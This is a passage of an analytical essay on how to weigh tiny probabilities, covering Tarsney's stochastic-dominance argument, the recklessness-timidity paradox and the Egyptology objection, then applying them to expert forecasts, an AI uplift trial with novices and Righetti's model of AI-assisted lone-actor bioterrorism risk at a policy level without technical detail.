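The rule becomes much stricter for someone who cares about the total value in the world and does not know how much there is already, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty. Suppose the choice is between doing nothing and a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. For any level of total value x, success raises the world to at least x if the rest of the world was up to two lives short of it. Failure takes the world below x if the rest of the world was at x or less than one life above it.

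Success and failure are equally likely, but the range in which success helps is twice as wide as the range in which failure hurts. If the person considers neighbouring totals about equally probable, the gamble is more likely than inaction to reach x. The same is true for every x, so the gamble dominates, though it would not if the person knew the background exactly.

Tarsney calculates how closely dominance matches expected value for someone who is 95% confident that the background lies within a range of 1,000 lives. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two people. Expected value favours the gamble over inaction if p is above 25%, and dominance requires it if p is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 people, the threshold is 0.025% for expected value and about 0.3% for dominance, which is about twelve times as high.

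Suppose one option saves one life for certain and a second has a tiny chance of making an astronomical number of future lives possible. However many lives it could make possible, the second option cannot dominate the first if its probability of success is below roughly 1/s, where s is the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background value. Tarsney thinks s is at least a billion lives, so the threshold is probably no higher than 10⁻⁹.

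If the probability is well above the threshold and the long shot has the higher expected value, a rational person must choose it. At a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a person may instead save one life for certain, even if the long shot could save 10⁵² lives and so would save 10²² in expectation.

This threshold avoids some problems of a cut-off. It depends on the total probability of reaching a level of value, so nobody can get below it by splitting an outcome into several less likely ones. It also rises with the size of the sure benefit. If s is a billion and the safe option saves 1,000 people, the threshold is about one in a million. When the probability is below the threshold, a person may still choose the long shot.

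The argument requires uncertainty in which very large and very small totals do not become improbable too quickly. Tarsney argues that this is reasonable because nobody knows of an upper limit to the number of galaxies or knows whether the average life in them is good or bad. He says little about an infinite universe, which would complicate the argument. People who give no weight to the total value of the universe can object that distant galaxies are irrelevant to their choices, but Tarsney suspects that they are similarly uncertain about whatever they do value.

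### Recklessness, timidity and going round in circles

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Wilkinson uses the same reasoning to argue for fanaticism, and the version here uses Wilkinson's numbers.

A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems clearly better than saving one life for certain. A probability of 0.999999², or about 99.9998%, of saving a number of lives that has ten billion zeros seems better still. Each further trade multiplies the probability by 0.999999 and raises the number of lives enormously. After about 18.4 million trades, the probability of saving anyone is below one in a hundred million, and more trades will push it below any given positive number. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last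 must be better than saving one life for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts this conclusion reckless, which is close to what Wilkinson calls a fanatic. A timid person rejects at least one of the trades, however large the new prize is. The remaining option is to accept every trade but deny that the last gamble is better than the sure life. Preferences of this kind are non-transitive, so the person can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A. If they also prefer the sure life to the last gamble, their preferences go in a circle, which exposes them to a money pump.

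Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, including the sense of absurdity that would lead many people to reject recklessness. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk is negligible. They are weaker evidence against intuitions about a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because the objection to fanaticism there doesn't depend on confusing the chance with zero.

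The best reply to the continuum argument is to be timid. The argument assumes that some proportional fall in probability is small enough that a larger prize can always make up for it, a principle Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs. A ceiling on value contradicts this principle. If we apply the function above to lives saved, a person accepts the first two trades and refuses the third, because the prize's value is by then so close to the ceiling that no larger prize can make up for even a one-in-a-million loss of probability. Wilkinson concedes that someone might find this less counterintuitive than fanaticism.

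But Wilkinson also argues that timid people face a dilemma. Suppose that no prize is large enough to make a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of it better than saving a thousand lives for certain. Either some prize is large enough to make that chance better than a smaller sure benefit, such as saving one life, or none is.

If badness has a ceiling, multiplying all the losses by the same number can reverse a person's preference. With the ceiling of ten billion, a person would accept the sure loss of a million lives to avoid a 10% chance of losing 20 million. If both losses were 10,000 times larger, the person would prefer the gamble, because the sure loss would have a badness of five billion and the gamble an expected badness of about 0.95 billion. Wilkinson finds it absurd that the scale should matter when each life is worth the same. Defenders of a ceiling can answer that such reversals are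 part of what having a ceiling means.

The person can avoid depending on scale by holding that no prize at those odds is better than even the slightest sure benefit. But then, for some pair of probabilities as close together as one likes, an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Ordinary cut-offs have this problem too. Anyone who thinks it is worse than depending on scale has a reason to prefer a ceiling to a cut-off.

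### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The Egyptology objection began as a criticism of the view that the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects the average. Most people think a choice should not depend on events it cannot change. Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism has a version of this problem.

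Someone might think that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving any number of lives. Adding the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt to both options should not change that ranking, if the person knows what that value is. Wilkinson calls this principle Background Independence. People who put a ceiling on the total value of the world have to reject it, because on their view, the more good lives ancient Egypt contained, the closer the world is to the ceiling and the less it matters to save somebody today.

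Suppose instead that the person accepts Background Independence but is unsure how much value ancient Egypt contained. As in Tarsney's argument, enough uncertainty of the right kind makes the gamble stochastically dominate the sure life if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson notes that a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, has enough uncertainty if its scale is at least the sure benefit divided by the gamble's probability, which here is 100 million lives. Unless they reject stochastic dominance, which almost no decision theorist does, the person must now prefer the gamble. Their choice therefore depends on their uncertainty about ancient Egypt.

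Wilkinson considers this version milder, since a person may know enough about Egypt to rule out such extreme uncertainty. In the stronger version, the uncertainty concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists understand less well, and years of research would reveal exactly how much value it contained. Under Background Independence, the person would then return to their original view that the gamble is no better, whatever the research found. So they must prefer the gamble today while knowing that they would stop preferring it if they learned more. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and thinks it is a worse result than accepting fanaticism.

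Tarsney's reply is to accept the influence of background uncertainty. The case for stochastic dominance is stronger than any intuition about Egypt, because a dominated option gives an equal or lower chance of reaching every level of value. If our uncertainty about the universe makes some apparently fanatical gambles dominant, Tarsney regards that as a discovery about those gambles. This reply explains why the Egyptian case may be less absurd than it sounds, but leaves the conflict between present and future preferences unresolved.

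Fanatics face a similar conflict, however. In one version of the St. Petersburg game, each prize is so large that a fanatic would prefer the game's tiny chance of winning it to the certainty of the previous prize. If value has no upper limit, fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist. The fanatic must then prefer the whole game to every prize it could produce. After winning any of them, they would give it up to play again, and they know this in advance. Wilkinson's objection therefore applies to both sides, and is not enough on its own to show that accepting fanaticism is the less problematic option.

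### From one in a hundred to one in a hundred million

Suppose a precaution would lower the chance that an engineered pathogen ends humanity, but the money it costs could instead save some number of lives for certain. The table shows the largest number of those lives we should give up under each view, for each reduction in that chance. The ceiling is the one on losses from the first example, and the dominance figures assume that s is one billion lives and that the future is astronomically large.

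| View | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, counting the eight billion people now alive | 80 million | 800,000 | 80 |
| Expected value, counting 10¹⁶ lives | 100 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| Ceiling of ten billion on losses | About 101 million | About 1 million | About 100 |
| Stochastic dominance | Roughly 10 million required, more permitted | Roughly 100,000 required, more permitted | Roughly 10 required, more permitted |
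| Fanaticism alone | Depends on the future | Depends on the future | Depends on the future |

Tarsney thinks the background uncertainty is probably much greater than a billion lives, which would raise the dominance figures. Fanaticism provides no such figures because it implies only that, for each probability, some loss would be large enough. A commenter on a forum post summarising Wilkinson's Global Priorities Institute working paper makes this point about arguments for protecting the far future. Wilkinson can make the prize as large as the argument needs, but facts about the universe limit how many people could ever live.

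In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, uncapped expected value is reckless and the ceiling is timid. Someone with non-transitive preferences has no single figure at any of the three probabilities, because they might accept the precaution when comparing it with one alternative and refuse it when comparing it with another.

These views differ little on an attack that kills a million people and leaves civilisation standing. Lowering its probability by one in a hundred is worth about as much as saving 10,000 lives for certain, and lowering it by one in ten thousand is worth about as much as saving 100. The ceiling barely changes these figures because a million is far below ten billion. Dominance gives similar figures because a million lives is small compared with the background uncertainty. Fanaticism adds nothing because the toll is fixed. A reduction of one in a hundred million saves a hundredth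 of a life in expectation, so none of these views requires anyone to give up even one certain life for it.

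## Expert forecasts of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people

The case for guarding against an epidemic that kills 100,000 people depends heavily on how likely one is, because the stakes are not astronomical. Biological attacks have been too rare to calculate the probability from past frequencies, so researchers have asked experts and forecasters to estimate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) was the largest study of expert opinion on the subject when it appeared. LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

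The experts also considered thirteen assumptions about what AI might be able to do by early 2026. Their median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, though certain safeguards would bring it most of the way back down. Some of the experts came from biosecurity think tanks and workshops, and people may choose that work because they already think the risk is high. But the superforecasters, whom the institute invited for their results in geopolitical tournaments, gave similar answers.

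A forecaster who gives both 0.3% and 1.5% must have thought that AI would probably not pass the test in time. If q is the probability that it passes and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q is at most 20%. The median respondent expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but it had already done so before the study appeared. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in April 2025.

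Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the median expert should then have moved to 1.5%. But someone who learns that AI has passed a test years early may decide that the test matters less than they thought. When the institute surveyed a similar panel later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the panel and the question were slightly different and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Still, it is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the experts' current forecast.

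### A trial with 153 beginners

The later survey accompanied a laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial measured uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves a person's success at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques.

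Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped a little, but a fivefold benefit looks very unlikely.

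Most forecasters had expected more participants to succeed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, predicting 8% and 16%.

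The same 77 people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

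This event is broader than the one in the first survey, because an outbreak that killed few people would count if it did enough economic damage. Parry and colleagues also define "human-caused" to include accidents, such as laboratory leaks. Their 0.3% therefore includes accidents and non-AI attacks, so the probability of AI-enabled bioterrorism alone must be lower. If it accounted for a tenth of the total, its probability would be 0.03% a year.

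Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what they would forecast if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a larger effect. The median forecast for the outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These medians lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. This suggests a risk of about 0.2% even if no beginner could do the work, presumably from accidents and from people who already have the skills. The inference is rough because the medians may come from different people.

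The respondents did not expect such large effects soon. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. On the same straight line, 11% corresponds to an outbreak risk of about 0.4%.

The trial may understate what AI can now do. One of its senior authors, writing for the AI-evaluation organisation METR (2026), points out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. The trial also tested only beginners, and AI might help experts more. However, Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

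*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that bad advice from the models was part of the problem. It looked at a task that began with a planning step on a computer. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, whereas the original analysis counted 56 as having planned correctly. Twelve of the 56 completed the task, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. That lower rate had made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift.

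Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. This makes the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% look less reliable, since respondents lowered their forecasts for 2028 after seeing what models could do in 2025. It doesn't justify adopting the 0.7% forecast, which assumes a fivefold difference in completed laboratory work.

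### The same forecasts over thirty years

The forecasters gave estimates only for 2028. The last column of the table converts each annual estimate to a thirty-year figure, assuming it stays the same every year.

| Forecast | Chance per year | As odds | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later survey, 25th percentile before the trial results | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 | About 0.15% |
| Later survey, median after the trial results | 0.2% | 1 in 500 | About 6% |
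| Median in both surveys before the trial results | 0.3% | 1 in 333 | About 9% |
| Later survey, median if 25% of beginners succeed with AI | 0.7% | 1 in 143 | About 19% |
| Later survey, 75th percentile before the trial results | 1% | 1 in 100 | About 26% |
| Later survey, median if 50% of beginners succeed with AI | 1.3% | 1 in 77 | About 32% |
| 2025 study, median if AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 1 in 67 | About 36% |

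All these figures are above Lewis's threshold of one in a million. The median of 0.3% is 3,000 times as high, and the 25th percentile is 50 times as high. The median is about six trillion times Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion.

The older, higher cut-offs exclude more of the forecasts. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 excludes the 25th-percentile forecast over one year but not over thirty. Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1 in 32 excludes every annual figure in the table, including 1.5%, but only the lowest thirty-year figure. A government that adopted Bernoulli's cut-off would ignore a 3% chance of an epidemic next year.

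The risk can also look negligible when divided among everyone alive. If the epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, a 0.3% annual chance amounts to 300 expected deaths a year, or about a 1 in 27 million chance of death for each person. That is far below the Health and Safety Executive's guideline of one in a million, but the guideline is for one person's risk, and a government has to consider the 1-in-333 chance each year that all 100,000 die.

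### How much doubt would make the risk negligible

A critic who accepts this arithmetic could still object that the forecasts rest on too little evidence to use. An article about the 2025 study, republished by Wish Pittsburgh, notes that very rare events are especially hard to forecast. The historical record can't settle the matter either. If the true risk had been 0.3% a year for a century, the chance of no such epidemic in that time would have been 74%, compared with 99.5% at 0.005% a year. A century without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.3, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 60.

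Experts have also given alarming forecasts before. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a 2005 survey by US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That is about 13% a year, though for a much broader class of attacks. Righetti adds that experts can reach very different conclusions about such risks even when they use similar models.

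But experts can also underestimate a danger. In mid-March 2020, 18 specialists in modelling infectious disease predicted how many COVID-19 cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 10,500 and 81,500. The number reported was 139,061. The respondents in the 2025 study likewise underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists. Because experts err in both directions, their poor record is a reason to consider a wide range of probabilities, including higher ones.

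The forecasts in the later survey vary widely, but their average isn't tiny. A quarter of respondents gave at least 1%, another quarter gave between 0.3% and 1%, and a third quarter gave between 0.005% and 0.3%. Even if everyone in the lowest quarter had answered zero, the mean would be at least about 0.33%. Some people in that quarter may have given answers below one in a million, but an overall estimate that low would require giving almost no weight to the other three-quarters of respondents.

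GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) gives a more principled argument for mistrusting rough estimates. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, compares a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, because three reviews are weak evidence of how good a place is. Karnofsky argues that we should treat estimates of how much good an action will do in the same way, starting with a prior, meaning what we would expect before seeing the estimate, and moving away from it only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies.

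Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action has a value of X. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is

X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is adjusted to 5, while the same estimate with an error of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1. If the error is always as large as the claim, a claim of X has an adjusted value of X / (1 + X²). A mugger who raises his claim from 10 to 100 therefore lowers its adjusted value from about 0.1 to about 0.01.

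The size of the adjustment depends heavily on the prior. David Barry, a commenter on the post, considered a charity with a raw estimate of $100 per life saved, which he assumed put it among the best 5% of its kind. One should expect a typical charity of that kind to save a life for about $4,500 if the cost-effectiveness of most of them varied by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if it varied by a factor of only 10.

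A simpler sceptical view is that the forecast is probably baseless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the 0.3% figure is meaningless and the true risk is zero, and a 10% chance that the risk is 0.3% a year. Their overall probability is then 0.1 × 0.3% = 0.03% a year, or about 1 in 3,300, which comes to about 0.9% over thirty years. To get the annual figure down to one in a million, they would have to be about 99.97% sure that there is no risk at all.

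If only a tenth of the 0.3% concerns AI-enabled attacks and there is a 90% chance that the forecast is baseless, the probability is still 0.003% a year, or 30 times one in a million. If the person instead starts from the 25th percentile of 0.005%, being 98% sure that the estimate is baseless is enough to lower the probability to one in a million.

Karnofsky would object to this method. He rejects the argument that an action must be worthwhile because its expected value remains high even if the analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong. Even a deduction that large does not depend on how extravagant the claim is, so the mugger can always cancel it by promising more. In the comments, he makes the same criticism of a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord that supposes a 90% chance that its own argument is flawed. Ord replies that he also adjusts estimates using a prior, but that a bell curve is the wrong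 shape for such cases, even on a logarithmic scale.

The two methods diverge most when a claim has no upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, and the forecasters did not choose 0.3% after hearing how much the sceptic would deduct. We can also apply Karnofsky's method to the logarithm of the forecast, as he allows, because small probabilities vary by factors of ten. Suppose a person's prior is centred on a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If they consider the forecast as reliable as the prior, the adjusted estimate is about 1 in 5,800. If the forecast's error is twice as large as the spread of the prior, the forecast gets a fifth of the weight, and the estimate is about 1 in 32,000. These are medians. The expected probability is higher, because a true risk ten times above the median raises the average more than one ten times below it lowers the average.

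The result can fall below one in a million only if the prior is also below one in a million, and usually far below. With a prior centred on one in a billion a year and equal weights, the result is still about 1 in 580,000. If the forecast gets only a fifth of the weight, the result falls to about 1 in 50 million. Karnofsky's method can therefore produce a Pascalian probability only for someone already nearly certain that no such epidemic would happen. The weakness of the experts' evidence doesn't justify that confidence, so such a person needs another reason for it.

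Karnofsky's argument applies more strongly to estimates of what a particular donation or policy would achieve. These estimates multiply the probability of an epidemic by other guesses, such as how likely anyone is to adopt a safeguard and how likely it is to stop an attacker. Each guess adds error, and a very high estimate may result more from those errors than from the 0.3% probability.

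## A model of lone attackers helped by AI

The forecasters gave a single number covering every kind of human-caused epidemic. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, instead estimates the risk from one kind of attack step by step, so a critic can see which estimate to dispute. In the model, the attacker is an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people. The model therefore leaves out accidents, state programmes, larger groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person.

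### From 220 million people to 0.15% a year

Righetti starts with everyone in the world who could afford the equipment and sorts them by training. Righetti then estimates what share of each group could make a known virus in a working laboratory, what share of those would also get past practical obstacles such as the police, and how likely a given person is to try in a given year. Multiplying these figures gives the chance of an attack. About 20% of attacks would become epidemics.

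| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering bachelors | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 220 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | – |
| Share of those who would not be stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% | – |
| People who could do both | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| Chance that a given person tries in a year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million | – |
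| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.77% |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.005% | 0.15% |

The total matches Righetti's own result of 0.15% a year, which comes from 100,000 simulations that drew each input at random from a range. The middle 90% of the results run from 0.02% to 1.4%. PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but contribute about three-quarters of the risk.

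The third row is the share who succeed, as Righetti's detailed working shows, so the model multiplies by it directly. The summary tables mislabel it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". If that label were right, the police would stop trained biologists more often than amateurs, which is the opposite of what Righetti argues. Taking the label literally would hardly change the baseline, but it would more than double the estimate for a world with more capable AI.

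### What AI would change

The main AI scenario assumes that AI systems have passed two tests. In a randomised trial, they raised the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science who could make a virus within three months from 1% to 11%. A panel of security experts also rated the attack plans that such people wrote with AI as satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier exercise, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

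Righetti estimates that if nobody added safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000), and Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion a year. The number of people able to carry out an attack would grow elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk would grow only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less likely to try.

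Much of this increase comes from assumptions beyond the trial result. Changing only the bachelors' success rate in the table, from 1% to 11%, raises the annual chance to about 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the PhDs' success rate and raise everyone else's to 1%, which brings the chance to about 0.68%. The rest, about two-fifths of the final figure, comes from assuming that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try once they knew that AI could help them. That assumption is plausible, but no laboratory trial could show that it is true.

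In another scenario, AI also helps people find new pathogens. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year because the average epidemic is four times as deadly.

It is unclear whether current AI would pass the tests. The mid-2025 trial with beginners found no increase of this size, but it used older models. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI and biology repeatedly said that testing lags behind the models, so evaluators can demonstrate less than the models can do in practice.

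### Medians, averages and eleven reviewers

An epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people on average. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750 expected deaths a year. Righetti's figure of 2,000 is lower because it is a median, whereas 2.5 million is an average. The death toll ranges from 100,000 to 10 million, and a few very deadly epidemics raise the average well above one million, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

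Even multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the product. Suppose two independent numbers are each 1 with a probability of 60% and 10 otherwise. The median of each is 1, but their product is 1 only 36% of the time, so the median of the product is 10. Similarly, adding medians does not generally give the median of the sum. Righetti's median chances of an attack by the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three together is about 1%.

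This matters for expected-value reasoning, which uses averages. If the simulated results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as most of the inputs do, the widths of the ranges imply an average of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. The average annual chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.35% to 2.6%. Someone who accepts all of Righetti's ranges should therefore be more worried than the headline figures suggest.

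Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in early 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median for the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). Their median for expected deaths per year was 2,000 without AI (100 to 68,000) and 8,000 with it (550 to 250,000). The reviewers expected AI to make less difference than Righetti did. Some thought the assumption that more people would attempt an attack was too speculative, and one doubted AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

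The similarity of the baselines is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and figures, which may have moved their answers closer to those figures. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

### One person's chance and everyone's

According to the table, the chance that a given person attempts an attack in a given year is about 1 in 3 million for a PhD, 1 in 33 million for someone with a science bachelor's degree, and 1 in 100 million for anyone else. Righetti puts the chance that at least one of these 220 million people carries out an attack at about 1% a year. An official who considered them one at a time and ignored every chance below one in a million would dismiss them all and conclude that there will be no attack.

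This is the same problem of splitting a risk that arose with water levels, but here the estimates are real. A defender of discounting has to say whether the rule applies to each attacker's probability or to the total. The total is the better choice for most decisions about AI, because a developer who releases a model, or a government that regulates it, affects everyone who might misuse it. An epidemic is also just as bad for its victims if the attacker was one of many people who were each unlikely to cause it.

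The average chance per person is also a poor guide to danger because it depends on whom we choose to count. Leaving out the 200 million people without a science degree would raise the average about tenfold but slightly reduce the total. An official could make the average as small as they liked by counting more people who pose no threat.

One person's chance is the right figure when a decision concerns only that person. Suppose a university considers turning away a randomly chosen doctoral student in biology. By the table's figures, each PhD adds about 1 in 130 million to the annual chance of an epidemic, or 0.02 expected deaths a year. Turning the student away would lose everything they might discover and unfairly treat an innocent person as a suspect. These are good reasons to admit the student, even without treating the chance as zero.

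The asteroid operators had a harder problem, because whether each should fire depended on strangers they couldn't control. A government that sets one rule for every AI developer in its country avoids this difficulty and can compare the total risk with and without the rule.

The individual chances can be added because they barely overlap, with only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of two attacks in the same year on these figures. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that assigning probabilities normally requires events that are separate from one another and that somebody can describe. Attacks by different people meet that condition well enough. But the paper's main concern is that advanced AI could cause many harms nobody has yet imagined, so no list of them is complete.

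Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI this capable. Someone who dismissed lone attackers, then organised groups, then states, because each fell below a probability cut-off, would again be splitting the risk into pieces, though larger ones.

### Whether skill can be put into words

Sceptics argue that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Laboratory work also involves a lot of troubleshooting, because a procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in another. A beginner may not notice the failure.

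Righetti collects several examples. The virologist Angela Rasmussen spent half a PhD trying to make a procedure of this kind work. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who studied Aum Shinrikyo, suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge may explain one of the cult's failures, since a skilled researcher needed six months of practice in a leading laboratory to learn the technique involved. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk.

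On the other side, Righetti notes that many standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that equipment and instructions have since become simpler. Talent also varies, so a few beginners may learn quickly even if most never would. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the importance of tacit knowledge itself. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb, and argue that AI models can put into words what such projects need to succeed. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recreating a live virus.

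The bomber's success shows that a determined amateur can master difficult practical work alone. But success in chemistry is weak evidence about virology, and we can infer little from one success about how many people tried and failed. The dialogues with the models are evidence about the quality of the advice, but somebody still has to carry it out. In the beginners' trial, access to AI did not raise the share who completed the core tasks. But 6.6% of those without AI completed them, well above the 1% that Righetti assumes for people with a bachelor's degree in science, although the organisers supplied the laboratory.

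An attacker's success depends on persistence as well as skill. From studies of past plots and a survey of experts, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. The median respondent thought someone with a bachelor's degree in science would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the predicted successes in this group therefore come from the few who would persist for at least a year. To raise the group's success rate much, AI would have to help the far larger number who would otherwise give up within about six months.

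The dispute about tacit knowledge is mostly about how much AI adds to the risk. If only PhDs can ever make a virus, the table gives an annual risk of 0.12% without AI. With AI, the risk would be 0.23% if AI doubles the PhDs' success rate, and still 0.12% if AI does not help them. So if the sceptics are right about amateurs, most of the predicted increase disappears, but the risk is still more than 1 in 1,000 a year. It would fall below 1 in 10,000 only if fewer than about 2% of the PhDs could succeed. Righetti's figure of 20% is a compromise between the roughly 11% implied by the survey and an earlier expert estimate of 55% to 75% for highly skilled people.

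### How rarely anyone tries

The estimate of how many people would try is harder to defend. Terrorists have never succeeded with an infectious virus, and biological attacks of all kinds killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Most terrorists want attention or political concessions, which they can seek with simpler weapons, and an epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

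Righetti replies that a lone attacker may have no supporters to protect, and that some extremists have openly wished for a disease that would reduce the human population. Public records also miss plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. For example, about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century are public, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

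Even so, the rates in the table look high. If 0.03 in a million a year holds for all 20 million science bachelors, we would expect 18 of them to have tried in the past thirty years, but Righetti counts only about two known cases in which such a person might have chosen an epidemic pathogen if one had been available.

One of the comparisons behind the rates also appears to contain an arithmetical error. The main text treats attempts to start an epidemic as about as common as plots to assassinate a US president, and gives the rate of such plots as 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. An appendix gives the rate as one per 400 million person-years, based on the same 32 plots since the Second World War and an average population of 175 million adults. The appendix is right, because 175 million adults over almost eighty years make about 14 billion person-years.

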